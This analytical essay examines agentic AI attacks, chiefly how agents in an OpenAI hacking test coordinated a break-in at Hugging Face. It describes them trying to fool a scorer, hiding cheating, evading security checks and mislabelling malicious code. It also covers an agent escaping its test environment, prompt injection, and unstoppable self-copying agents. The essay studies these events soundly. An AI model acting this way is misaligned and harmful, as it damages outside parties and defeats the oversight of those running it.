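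In September, Mills (2026) reported a much higher figure in *Scoop*, writing that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. A total that large presumably includes many failed attempts and minor rule violations. Calculating a rate from any of these counts would require knowing how many runs the companies carried out and what they counted as an incident.

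### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI's tests do provide rates. In an exercise with seven models, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Cross notes that these actions took place on the live internet. If all the runs were comparable, the share with an unsanctioned action would be 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 per cent. But the exercise combined different models, and an "unsanctioned action" may be much less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face.

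In a later simulated test, AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that victims later install. Nobody had asked the agents to carry one out. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack against targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

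Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but that does not show that Astra was four times as willing to attack. The test counted completed attacks, and Sol may have failed at some that Astra had the skill to finish. This distinction hardly matters to potential victims, because the number of successful undirected attacks will rise if skill improves while willingness stays the same.

### Which safeguards were off

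OpenAI normally runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests, but it had switched them off for ExploitGym to measure everything the models could do. The agents also ran without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, and without the standing instructions about staying within bounds that OpenAI's products give a model. AISI's test of Astra also ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

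People who use OpenAI's products face a smaller risk than these tests might suggest. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with its products' instructions and harness, and found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company checked. These are OpenAI's own early results, and no outside group has published a check of them.

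Even a hundredfold reduction may leave a fair number of attacks if enough agents are running. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5 per cent of agents on impossible tasks attack an outside system when they have no safeguards. The reduction would lower that rate to 1 in 2,000, so 100,000 such agents would still produce about 50 attacks.

The events of May and October show that an agent can attack even when its original task doesn't involve hacking. A request to fill in a spreadsheet is harmless, so a classifier that checks only requests would have no reason to block it. Auto-review is better suited to this problem because it checks what the agent is about to do, but OpenAI only recommends it to customers and does not require it.

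A monitoring system must be able to stop an agent as well as detect it. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run again got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint described by IBTimes UK, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

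## Is the agent an instrument or an attacker?

No person chose Hugging Face as a victim in July 2026, so the agents that broke in look more like attackers than like tools that someone misused. An obvious reply is that software is always an instrument, even when it does something its owner never wanted. Four features would make an agent an attacker:

- a goal
- a plan that serves the goal and changes when a step fails
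- a choice of target
- some grasp that the act is forbidden

An attacker has a goal, a plan and a target, and knows that the break-in isn't permitted. A crowbar has none of these. Knowing that the break-in isn't permitted separates an attack from a mistake. A security tester who mistypes an address and breaks into the wrong company has the first three, but thinks the break-in is permitted.

### What it takes to have a goal

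In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics. The design stance relies on knowing what the thing is for, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it should believe, given its situation, and what it should want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

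People take the intentional stance towards chess programs. An opponent can predict that a program will capture an undefended queen because it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, even though nobody can calculate its next move from the electrical state of its circuits. Dennett holds that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour in this way, it literally has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

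Other philosophers set a stricter standard for intention. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a commitment, not just a desire. Someone who intends to do something looks for ways to do it, avoids conflicting plans, and keeps adjusting their conduct until they have done it.

John Searle's requirement is harder to meet, because he argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. On Searle's view, a program has goals only in the sense that people interpret it as having them.

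A record of an agent's actions can show whether the agent meets Bratman's conditions, but not whether it meets Searle's, because the record would be the same with or without understanding.

### Why the agents joined the attack

The agents at Hugging Face acted on a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would score them, which shows how useful the intentional stance can be.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target program. Wijk and colleagues found that agents took less than four hours to work out how to calculate the flag for any task. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI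 ran no such check.

The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Some warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, since a flag that appeared too early in a transcript would reveal the cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. To predict this behavior, one has to know about the agents' false belief as well as their aim of getting a high score. From that aim alone, one would have expected them to submit the flags and stop.

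The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. GPT-5.6 Sol tagged between three and four motives per agent on average.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
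| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol tagged the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. Damage to Hugging Face does not appear among the motives. But Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail, and noticed that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The counts may therefore make the agents look more innocent than they were.

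One agent tried to postpone a group experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of finishing its task. It apparently went ahead after another agent argued that the result would save hundreds of others. Training rather than loyalty may explain this, since an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

Only a few agents in the group helped choose the target. On 9 July the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym and asked whether anyone had a login. Other agents took up the search. Most of the 700 or so agents that eventually took part were closer to recruits, because they joined an attack that was already under way.

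The group also behaved much as Bratman's account requires. Before the break-in, agents tried to create accounts and applied for access to private datasets, and a few applications succeeded. When others went unanswered, or Hugging Face rejected the applicants as bots, agents kept looking for ways around the obstacle until one of them found a flaw.

### Did the agents know that the attack was forbidden?

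Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, published in Fortune four weeks before the investigators' report, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The article cites OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account. Carreira said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that it "wasn't trying to break things".

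An intruder who doesn't want to damage anything can still know that the break-in is forbidden. The simulated commands are good evidence that the agents avoided damage, but not that they were unaware the break-in was forbidden. A careful human intruder might simulate commands too, because a simulation can also reveal whether stolen credentials would allow the real command.

The agents' instructions warned that they would fail if they used anything but the specified flaw. Their written reasoning shows they understood that this ruled out attacking Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness, but they found no agent that thought the attack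 was part of its task.

A few agents acted on their doubts. One recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Another had a key that would have let it delete or reboot the company's machines. It left the machines alone but kept using stolen credentials.

In a third case, an agent discovered that it could send email from a system the group had taken over, and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked for consent on the message board, and another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the first working Hugging Face credentials and devised the upload that exposed the company's files.

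Such restraint was rare, and no agent warned a human. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered doing so. Some agents thought reporting the problem was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks at both companies, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent labelled its malicious change to Hugging Face's private code as temporary network diagnostics. Sol's sympathy for the agents could have hidden worse examples. The agents also had little occasion to deceive people, since nobody was supervising them closely.

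The four tests separate these agents from two earlier automated attackers:

| Test | WannaCry worm, 2017 | Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign | Agents at Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Its author's | The operators' | OpenAI set the task; the agents added the aim of learning about the scorer |
| Plan | The author fixed it in advance | Claude worked out many of the steps | The agents made and revised it |
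| Target | Any vulnerable machine within reach | The operators chose it | A few of the agents chose it |
| Grasp that the act is forbidden | None | Unclear, since the operators described the work as defensive testing | Present in the written reasoning of many agents |

### A new kind of threat actor

Security analysts call whoever is behind an attack a threat actor. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system outside human control is a new kind of threat actor. The paper appeared on 23 June, less than three weeks before the break-in.

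Analysts usually assume that attackers have human motives, work at human speed and can think about and organise only as much as humans can. According to Bollinger and colleagues, none of these assumptions holds for an autonomous agent. When analysts discover a new Russian-backed group, they can draw on decades of writing about what such groups want. But a specialist the researchers interviewed called a rogue agent "a decontextualised threat" and compared it to an alien invasion. Bollinger and colleagues also mention an agent instructed to get its code accepted, which responded to a rejection by trying to damage the reviewer's reputation. They consider this unlike the behaviour in analysts' models, although a vindictive human programmer might do the same.

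The Hugging Face attack supports their claims about speed and about how badly an analyst can go wrong by assuming human motives. An analyst who listed the company's likely attackers by asking who wanted its money or secrets would not have thought of agents trying to pass a test.

Bollinger and colleagues were less accurate in two other expectations. They wrote that an agent has no associates or communications network for investigators to trace, but the agents at Hugging Face exchanged tens of thousands of messages, from which Wijk and colleagues could work out who had assigned tasks to whom. Bollinger and colleagues also expected an agent's intent to be opaque. It was opaque to Hugging Face, which did not have the transcripts, but investigators who had them could probably learn more about these agents' reasons than they usually learn about a human intruder's.

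Bollinger and colleagues recommend watching what a system does and which infrastructure it uses, because this is more reliable than guessing its intent. They acknowledge that the term "threat actor" risks treating a machine as a person, and say they use it only because it gives analysts a structured vocabulary.

### The over-attribution objection

A year before the attack, the AISI paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticised researchers for reading too much into the behaviour of AI systems. It compared research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

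The ape researchers reported impressive feats, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But they relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and did not consider more mundane explanations. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to talk with his own chimpanzee, Nim, eventually recorded and analysed every exchange. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. He also suggested that the chimpanzees had simply learned to keep signing until they got food or tickles.

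Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. Some experiments tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs, which is rather like the trainers' prompting. Researchers also quote a model's written reasoning as evidence of what the model thinks, though it may not reveal that. In one experiment, models given a hint about the answer to a test question often switched to the suggested answer, but their reasoning mentioned the hint only 20 to 30 per cent of the time.

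Some of these criticisms apply to the Hugging Face evidence. The table of motives relies on one model's reading of what other agents wrote. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI let the investigators quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word. The public version of the refusal to take part is a paraphrase. The investigators also could not run the main model, so they had no control condition to test whether agents that knew how OpenAI really scored the tasks would have left Hugging Face alone.

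Other criticisms apply less to this case. The agents' instructions did not prompt them to attack Hugging Face, and the break-in was real, whereas many scheming experiments use invented scenarios. Still, OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them when they got stuck, so they may simply have kept trying things, much as Nim kept signing. Summerfield and colleagues compare Nim's behaviour to reward hacking.

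This explains the agents' persistence, but not why they held back flags that would have earned full marks. Even a complete explanation from training would cover only how the agents came to behave as they did. Dennett could accept it and still predict their behaviour from their apparent beliefs and goals.

Summerfield and colleagues also accept that agents already form goals that nobody gave them. Their example is an agent with a coding task that decides to download a software library. It does so to complete the task it was given, and an agent can break into a system for the same reason.

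### Harm as an end and harm as a means

A saboteur who wipes a company's servers out of spite wants the harm itself. A thief who breaks in to copy a file accepts harm as a means, and would be just as happy if the company handed it over. The time the company's staff then spend repairing their systems is a side effect that the thief neither needs nor intends.

On Bratman's account, someone who intends a means works to bring it about and tries another way if the first fails, but makes no such effort for a side effect. The agents worked hard to get into Hugging Face, so the unauthorised access was a means. They made no comparable effort to make the company lose time or money. Bollinger and colleagues had predicted that a power-seeking agent would cause harm only as a side effect. That slightly understates what happened here, because unauthorised access is itself a harm and the agents aimed at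 it.

The agents' interest in Hugging Face also depended on its usefulness. An agent that had coordinated much of the research into cheating hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, which would not have mattered to a saboteur.

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how little ill will an attack requires. Suppose an agent's choices fit this rule, and it picks the action with the highest value:

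value = 100 × (chance of completing the task) − w × (harm to others)

The weight w is how heavily an agent counts harm against an action. An agent with a negative w favours harm, one with a w of zero is indifferent to it, and one with a positive w avoids harm but may accept some to finish the task.

Suppose that attacking another company has a 2 per cent chance of completing the task and does 10 units of harm, so its value is 2 − 10w. If an honest attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success and harms nobody, its value is 50, and the agent will attack only if w is below −4.8, which would take a strong preference for harm. If the task is impossible, an honest attempt has a value of 0, and the agent will attack whenever w is below 0.2. That includes agents that are indifferent to harm and some that mildly dislike it.

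Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and agents that expressed ethical doubts usually carried on, as the model would predict for a small positive w. Like Dennett's approach, the rule describes only the system's choices, not what happens inside it.

### Why the argument does not need a mind

In an uplift argument, the attacker's intent explains why an attack happens and why it hits a particular victim. In July, OpenAI's staff wanted an attack on practice programs, and in the first of the May incidents they wanted a completed spreadsheet. Neither purpose included an attack on a real service, so in both cases the agents themselves went from the assigned task to the attack.

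This remains true even if Searle is right and the agents understand nothing. If a passenger tells a driverless taxi to reach the airport by nine, the taxi might cut through a private garden to avoid traffic. If the owner then puts up a fence, the next taxi might find a gap. Whether or not the taxis intend anything, the passenger did not choose the garden, and the owner has to prepare for vehicles that search for ways around a fence.

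OpenAI helped to cause the attack by training agents to be persistent and telling them to hack, and it may be answerable for the attack as a result. But causing an attack is different from intending it, even indirectly, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have had a purpose that breaking into Hugging Face would have served.

In a delegated attack, the harm is part of the person's purpose, so the agent can remain that person's instrument even if it plans every step and picks the individual victims. The same model could therefore be an instrument in a criminal's campaign and an attacker in a badly designed test that nobody meant to cause harm.

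## Can these cases still be sorted into misuse, accident and structural risk?

People who plan for AI risks sort them into a few categories, partly to assign each risk to those who know how to prevent it. Most of the categories depend on who intended the harm, which was fairly easy to establish when a person typed every instruction but is harder when an agent can pick its own victim.

### Accident, misuse and structure

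By 2019 most writers on AI risk used two categories, misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) define misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when their motives are malicious. They define accidents as harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of misuse and accident cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system goes wrong. They therefore added a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the pressures and incentives people face. On one disputed interpretation of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains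 ran as intended, but they may still have helped to widen the war.

Their other example is a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so structural risk can overlap with the other two categories. One way to judge how much structure matters is to consider whether the risk would have stayed about the same if a single person had behaved differently.

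### Three later schemes

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) splits the old category of accidents into misalignment and mistakes. It divides risks mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the AI to cause harm that its developer did not want. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its actions will cause harm. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

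"Knowingly" has a special meaning here that does not require consciousness. An AI "knows" about a harm if the reason for its behaviour lies in the system itself or in its training, which Shah and colleagues call an intrinsic reason. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the AI had no information about. If an AI has no information that a user is at a funeral and jokes about death, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. If training rewarded behaviour that the designers would not endorse, the resulting harm counts as misalignment, even if the model could not state the reason.

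In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They label each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI is deployed, meaning released to the public or other end users.

*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, classifies risks to whole societies by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. If no single institution is mainly responsible, the category is "diffusion of responsibility", as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. The other categories depend on what the technology's creators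 intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists them as "bigger than expected", "worse than expected", wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation.

### Five cases in four schemes

Three past cases are useful for checking whether these categories still work: the 2025 espionage campaign, a test agent that attacked a real company because of a faulty set-up, and the break-in at Hugging Face. Two hypothetical cases involve people in other roles.

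In the first case, an outsider hijacks someone else's agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that sorts a company's email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to send out stored passwords, and follow it. In the second case, a shop owner tells an agent to get the shop to the top of the search results by Friday and to let nothing stop it. The agent breaks into a competitor's website and takes it offline.

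All four schemes are older than the three real cases, so the table applies their definitions to events that their authors did not discuss.

| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues | *TASRA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Misuse | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment | State weaponisation |
| Test agent with a mistaken target | Accident | Mistake | Human or AI, unintentional, before deployment | Bigger than expected |
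| Hugging Face | Accident | Misalignment | AI, intentional, mostly before deployment | Bigger than expected |
| Hijacked agent | Misuse | Unclear, because the adversary is not the user | Human, intentional, after deployment | Criminal weaponisation, though the criminal did not create the agent |
| Lawful goal without limits | Accident, or misuse if the instruction was unethical | Misalignment | AI and intentional, or human and unintentional; after deployment | Unclear, because the shop owner did not create the agent |

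The schemes classify the espionage campaign the same way if the attribution to China is correct. They also all treat the faulty test as a case where nobody meant to attack a real company. The *TASRA* column is the least certain because Critch and Russell had much larger harms in mind.

Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions, the Hugging Face attack and the faulty test are both accidents, although a correct web address would have prevented only the attack in the faulty test. Shah and colleagues separate the two cases. The Hugging Face attack counts as misalignment because it had an intrinsic reason, since OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, while the attack in the faulty test counts as a mistake. But if training had also taught the agent in the faulty test not to check whether a target belonged to the test, its error would have an intrinsic reason too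 and would count as misalignment.

In the MIT database, a risk is intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", but the definition does not specify whose goal. The agents expected to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not expect them to. If the agents' goal counts, the attack belongs among risks that an AI causes intentionally before deployment, which make up less than 2 per cent of the database. The two largest groups are risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment (18 per cent) and risks that AI causes unintentionally after deployment (15 per cent), which closely match the traditional ideas of misuse and accident. The percentages reflect what earlier authors wrote about, not how likely each risk is, so they suggest that few people had planned for an attack like the one in July 2026.

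It is also unclear whether the attack happened before or after deployment, because the agents used two models and only one is available to the public. Judged by each model's status, the attack happened partly before deployment and partly after, but judged by who was using the models at the time, it happened entirely before.

The hijacked agent is hard to classify under Shah and colleagues' scheme because they define misuse by the user's intent, and here the user is a victim. The agent does not detect that it is serving an outsider, so its actions look like a mistake, even though someone planned the harm.

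The shop owner's case raises the opposite problem. Under the same definitions it is not misuse, because the owner did not ask for a break-in. If the agent knew that its developer would object, the case is misalignment, and that description leaves out the owner. Yet a more careful instruction might well have prevented the attack. *TASRA* has a category called wilful indifference for people who do not care what harm they cause, but it concerns those who create a technology.

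### Does "accident" hide negligence?

"Accident" may seem too kind a word for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message board in June and advised that the test could continue. Three years before the attack, the AI researcher David Krueger made a similar complaint about how people describe existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He expected developers to deploy AI negligently unless regulation stopped them. He argued that calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests that someone wanted the disaster. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants that, but that many people will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

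Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind report, disagreed in the comments on the post. He wrote that "accident" seems to assign blame when a company releases a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had assigned plenty of blame.

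Krueger called Shah's argument a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less caution. He also clarified that he objects more to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options than to either word. This is the stronger part of his case, because people understand "accident" so differently that calling something one doesn't settle whether anyone was at fault, and a choice between the two leaves no obvious place for negligence. Seb Farquhar, also in the discussion, placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. The shop owner belongs in that middle category, and perhaps OpenAI does too.

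Calling the Hugging Face attack structural would not solve this problem. If OpenAI had stopped the test in June, the July attack would probably not have happened, so one organisation's behaviour made a difference. The structural explanation is more persuasive for the wider pattern, because agents from Anthropic and Meta also reached real organisations during tests. Much of the risk would remain even if OpenAI corrected all its errors. There is too little public evidence to say whether competition made these companies less careful, as it did at Uber.

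### Releasing an agent that nobody can stop

Someone might deliberately release an agent that can keep itself running and that nobody can recall or control afterwards.

In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document uses the strict definition of loss of control, in which there is no clear way to regain it, and lists deliberate release as one way this could happen. It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with considerable independence and earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. It concludes that current systems are not yet capable enough for a full loss of control.

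By that definition, the Hugging Face attack was not a loss of control, because OpenAI could shut down its agents once it knew what they were doing. A deliberately released agent that nobody can shut down could count as a loss of control, even if it does exactly what its owner wanted.

A simple model shows what "nobody can stop it" might mean. Suppose that each running copy of an agent sets up b new copies a month on average, and that defenders shut down a share d of the existing copies. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t months is

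N(t) = N₀ × (1 + b − d)^t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy of an agent makes an average of 0.3 new copies a month and defenders remove 20% of copies a month. After a year, 100 copies become about 314. If defenders remove 40% a month instead, only about 28 remain. The agent is beyond control as long as it copies itself faster than defenders remove the copies. Growth depends only on these two rates, so arresting the person who released the agent might deter others but would not remove any copies. The agent Symantec captured, which had instructions to reinfect cleaned machines, was an attempt at similar persistence.

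Shah and colleagues' definitions of misuse and misalignment don't cover every deliberate release of a harmful agent. Both definitions require that the harm go against the developer's intent. A person who modifies another developer's model and releases it to do harm is misusing it. But if that person built the agent and wanted it to be harmful and unstoppable, the harm is what the developer intended, so neither category applies.

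Rob Bensinger suggested a rule for mixed cases in the discussion of Krueger's post. If someone tries to become a dictator with AI but cannot make the system do what they want, the result is an accident, because their goal does not affect the outcome. The rule works for a thief whose agent attacks hospitals instead of banks. It works less well for someone who meant to put an agent beyond anyone's control. The rule does not count that release as an accident, because the person achieved their goal, even though nobody directs what the agent does next.

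### Grouping risks by remedy

Shah and colleagues allow for cases that fit several of their risk areas or none, calling the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They use them only to group risks that respond to similar measures. They would counter misuse by restricting bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities, monitoring users and protecting a model's weights from theft. They would counter misalignment by improving the model's training and by treating the model as an untrusted insider, with limits on what it can reach. For a mixed case, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights, they would start with measures from both areas.

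This defence is reasonable and works well for two of the five cases. Banning accounts stopped the espionage campaign. Bans would have been useless against the agents at Hugging Face, whose only user was OpenAI, but limiting what those agents could reach would have helped.

The defence is weaker for the test agent with a mistaken target. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, along with defences built to withstand adversaries, to prevent severe harm. In the misconfigured tests, Anthropic's models got past the defences of three real organisations, though the damage was far below what Shah and colleagues mean by severe. Still, an agent trying to break in uses all its skill even on the wrong target, which makes its mistakes more dangerous than most.

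Measures against one kind of risk can also undermine efforts against another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but a simpler version of the problem already exists. Training an agent to keep strictly to its operator's purpose might have kept it away from Hugging Face, but could also make it more dependable for a spy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung believe that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they look to technical controls and good governance to limit misuse.

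### Three ways to repair the categories

The simplest fix, giving a case several labels, does not show who did what. The Hugging Face case would be labelled misalignment with some negligence, and the hijacked agent would be labelled misuse combined with a mistake. But the espionage campaign could get the same two labels as the hijacked agent, since its operators misused Claude and seem to have deceived it about the purpose of the work. The remedies for these two cases are quite different, because a company can ban a spy's account, while banning the owner of a hijacked agent would punish the victim.

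Another option is to describe each case along separate axes. Chin uses seven:

- intent: whether the harm is intentional
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted
- entity: whether humans, an AI or both cause the harm
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether causes follow in a simple chain or interact in more complex ways
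- reach: whether the harm extends to outsiders
- order: whether the harm is direct or a later consequence of another effect

On these axes, the Hugging Face attack was an unintended success that involved many agents and harmed an outsider. That description is far more informative than "accident". But the intent axis does not identify whose intent matters, and none of the seven axes shows whether anyone could have stopped the agent. Two more specific axes would cover both points.

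| Case | Who intended the attack | Who could stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | The operators | The operators and Anthropic |
| Test agent with a mistaken target | Nobody intended an attack on a real company | The testers |
| Hugging Face | The agents, as a means to an end | OpenAI |
| Hijacked agent | The outsider | The agent's user |
| Lawful goal without limits | The agent, as a means to an end | The shop owner |
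| Deliberate release to cause harm | The person who released it | Nobody |

The espionage campaign and the deliberate release differ only in the last column, but that difference matters most to a potential victim. The table also includes the shop owner. Its weakness is that it covers a single moment and doesn't show what people knew. For example, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack on Hugging Face, but it learned of the attack only a week after it ended.

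The remaining option is to set out the sequence of causes. Chin does this as well, with flowcharts that run from a hazard, such as a model's dangerous ability, to an event and then to its consequences. In the Hugging Face case, the sequence starts with training that rewarded probing, continues with impossible tasks and missed warnings, and ends with the break-in. Misalignment describes the first step well and negligence may describe the missed warnings, so the whole case doesn't need a single label.

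A sequence also shows where and when someone could intervene. In the hijacking, an outsider plants the text, the agent treats it as an instruction, the agent has access to passwords, and the message goes out unchecked. Only the first step involves a malicious person, and the company can act on each of the others. In a deliberate release, restricting access to models can help until the release, but after that defenders have to find and shut down the copies.

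Of the three repairs, the sequence of causes handles all five cases best, but it needs far more evidence. Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because they had the agents' transcripts. Public accounts of the break-ins during Anthropic's tests are too brief for that. Sequences are also hard to count, and how far back to start them is a matter of judgement. Recording who intended each attack and who could have stopped it would work better for comparing the more than 80 incidents in which, according to California, OpenAI lost control of its agents.

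## Who is responsible for an attack that no person chose?

An agent can't go to prison or pay compensation. If only the agent intended an attack, either a person or company is responsible on some other ground, or nobody is. Criminal charges are hard to bring, because computer crimes usually require that a person meant to break in. Under civil law, a company can be liable for running a dangerous activity badly, even if it didn't intend an attack. California sued OpenAI on that basis in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

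### Intent in computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. Its broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Some other offences in the Act punish damage that the offender did not intend, but only if the offender intended the access. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, also requires its members to criminalise intentional unauthorised access. If intent were not required, a person could commit a crime by mistyping an address.

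Robert Morris, who wrote the Morris worm, argued that he had never meant to do any damage, and the worm did spread much faster than he had planned. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the prosecution only had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access. This was easy to show because he had written the worm to break into other people's machines.

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended any access to Hugging Face. The CFAA applies to "whoever" commits the acts it lists, which under US law covers companies and individuals but not software. A company normally commits a crime through an employee who has the necessary intent, and the employees here wanted to run a test on practice programs.

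A prosecutor might reply that a developer running enough agents knows that some of them will attack. If 1 agent in 2,000 attacks an outside system, a developer that runs 100,000 of them can be practically certain of at least one attack. Lawyers sometimes treat practical certainty as intent. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, would do so only when the harm falls on a particular victim or a small, localised group. Otherwise a company that builds skyscrapers would count as intending the injuries some of its workers are bound to suffer.

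The CFAA also lets victims sue, but they must show a violation of the Act, which again raises the question of intent. The Act expressly rules out suits for negligent software design.

### Innocent agency

Under the long-standing criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses someone unaware of the crime to carry it out is guilty as if they had done it themselves. In an 1840 English case, a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse poison and called it medicine. The nurse left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's young child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had not planned for the poison to reach the baby that way. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another to do something that would be a crime.

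These rules were written for human intermediaries, but a court could reach the same result by treating an agent as a tool. Either way, a person who delegates an attack to an agent is fairly clearly responsible for it. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that it was doing defensive testing, much as the mother told the nurse that the poison was medicine. The hacker who sent agents against online shops intended them to break in, but may not have known which shops they would get into. Someone who hijacks another person's agent with hidden instructions is also the offender, and the agent's owner is a victim.

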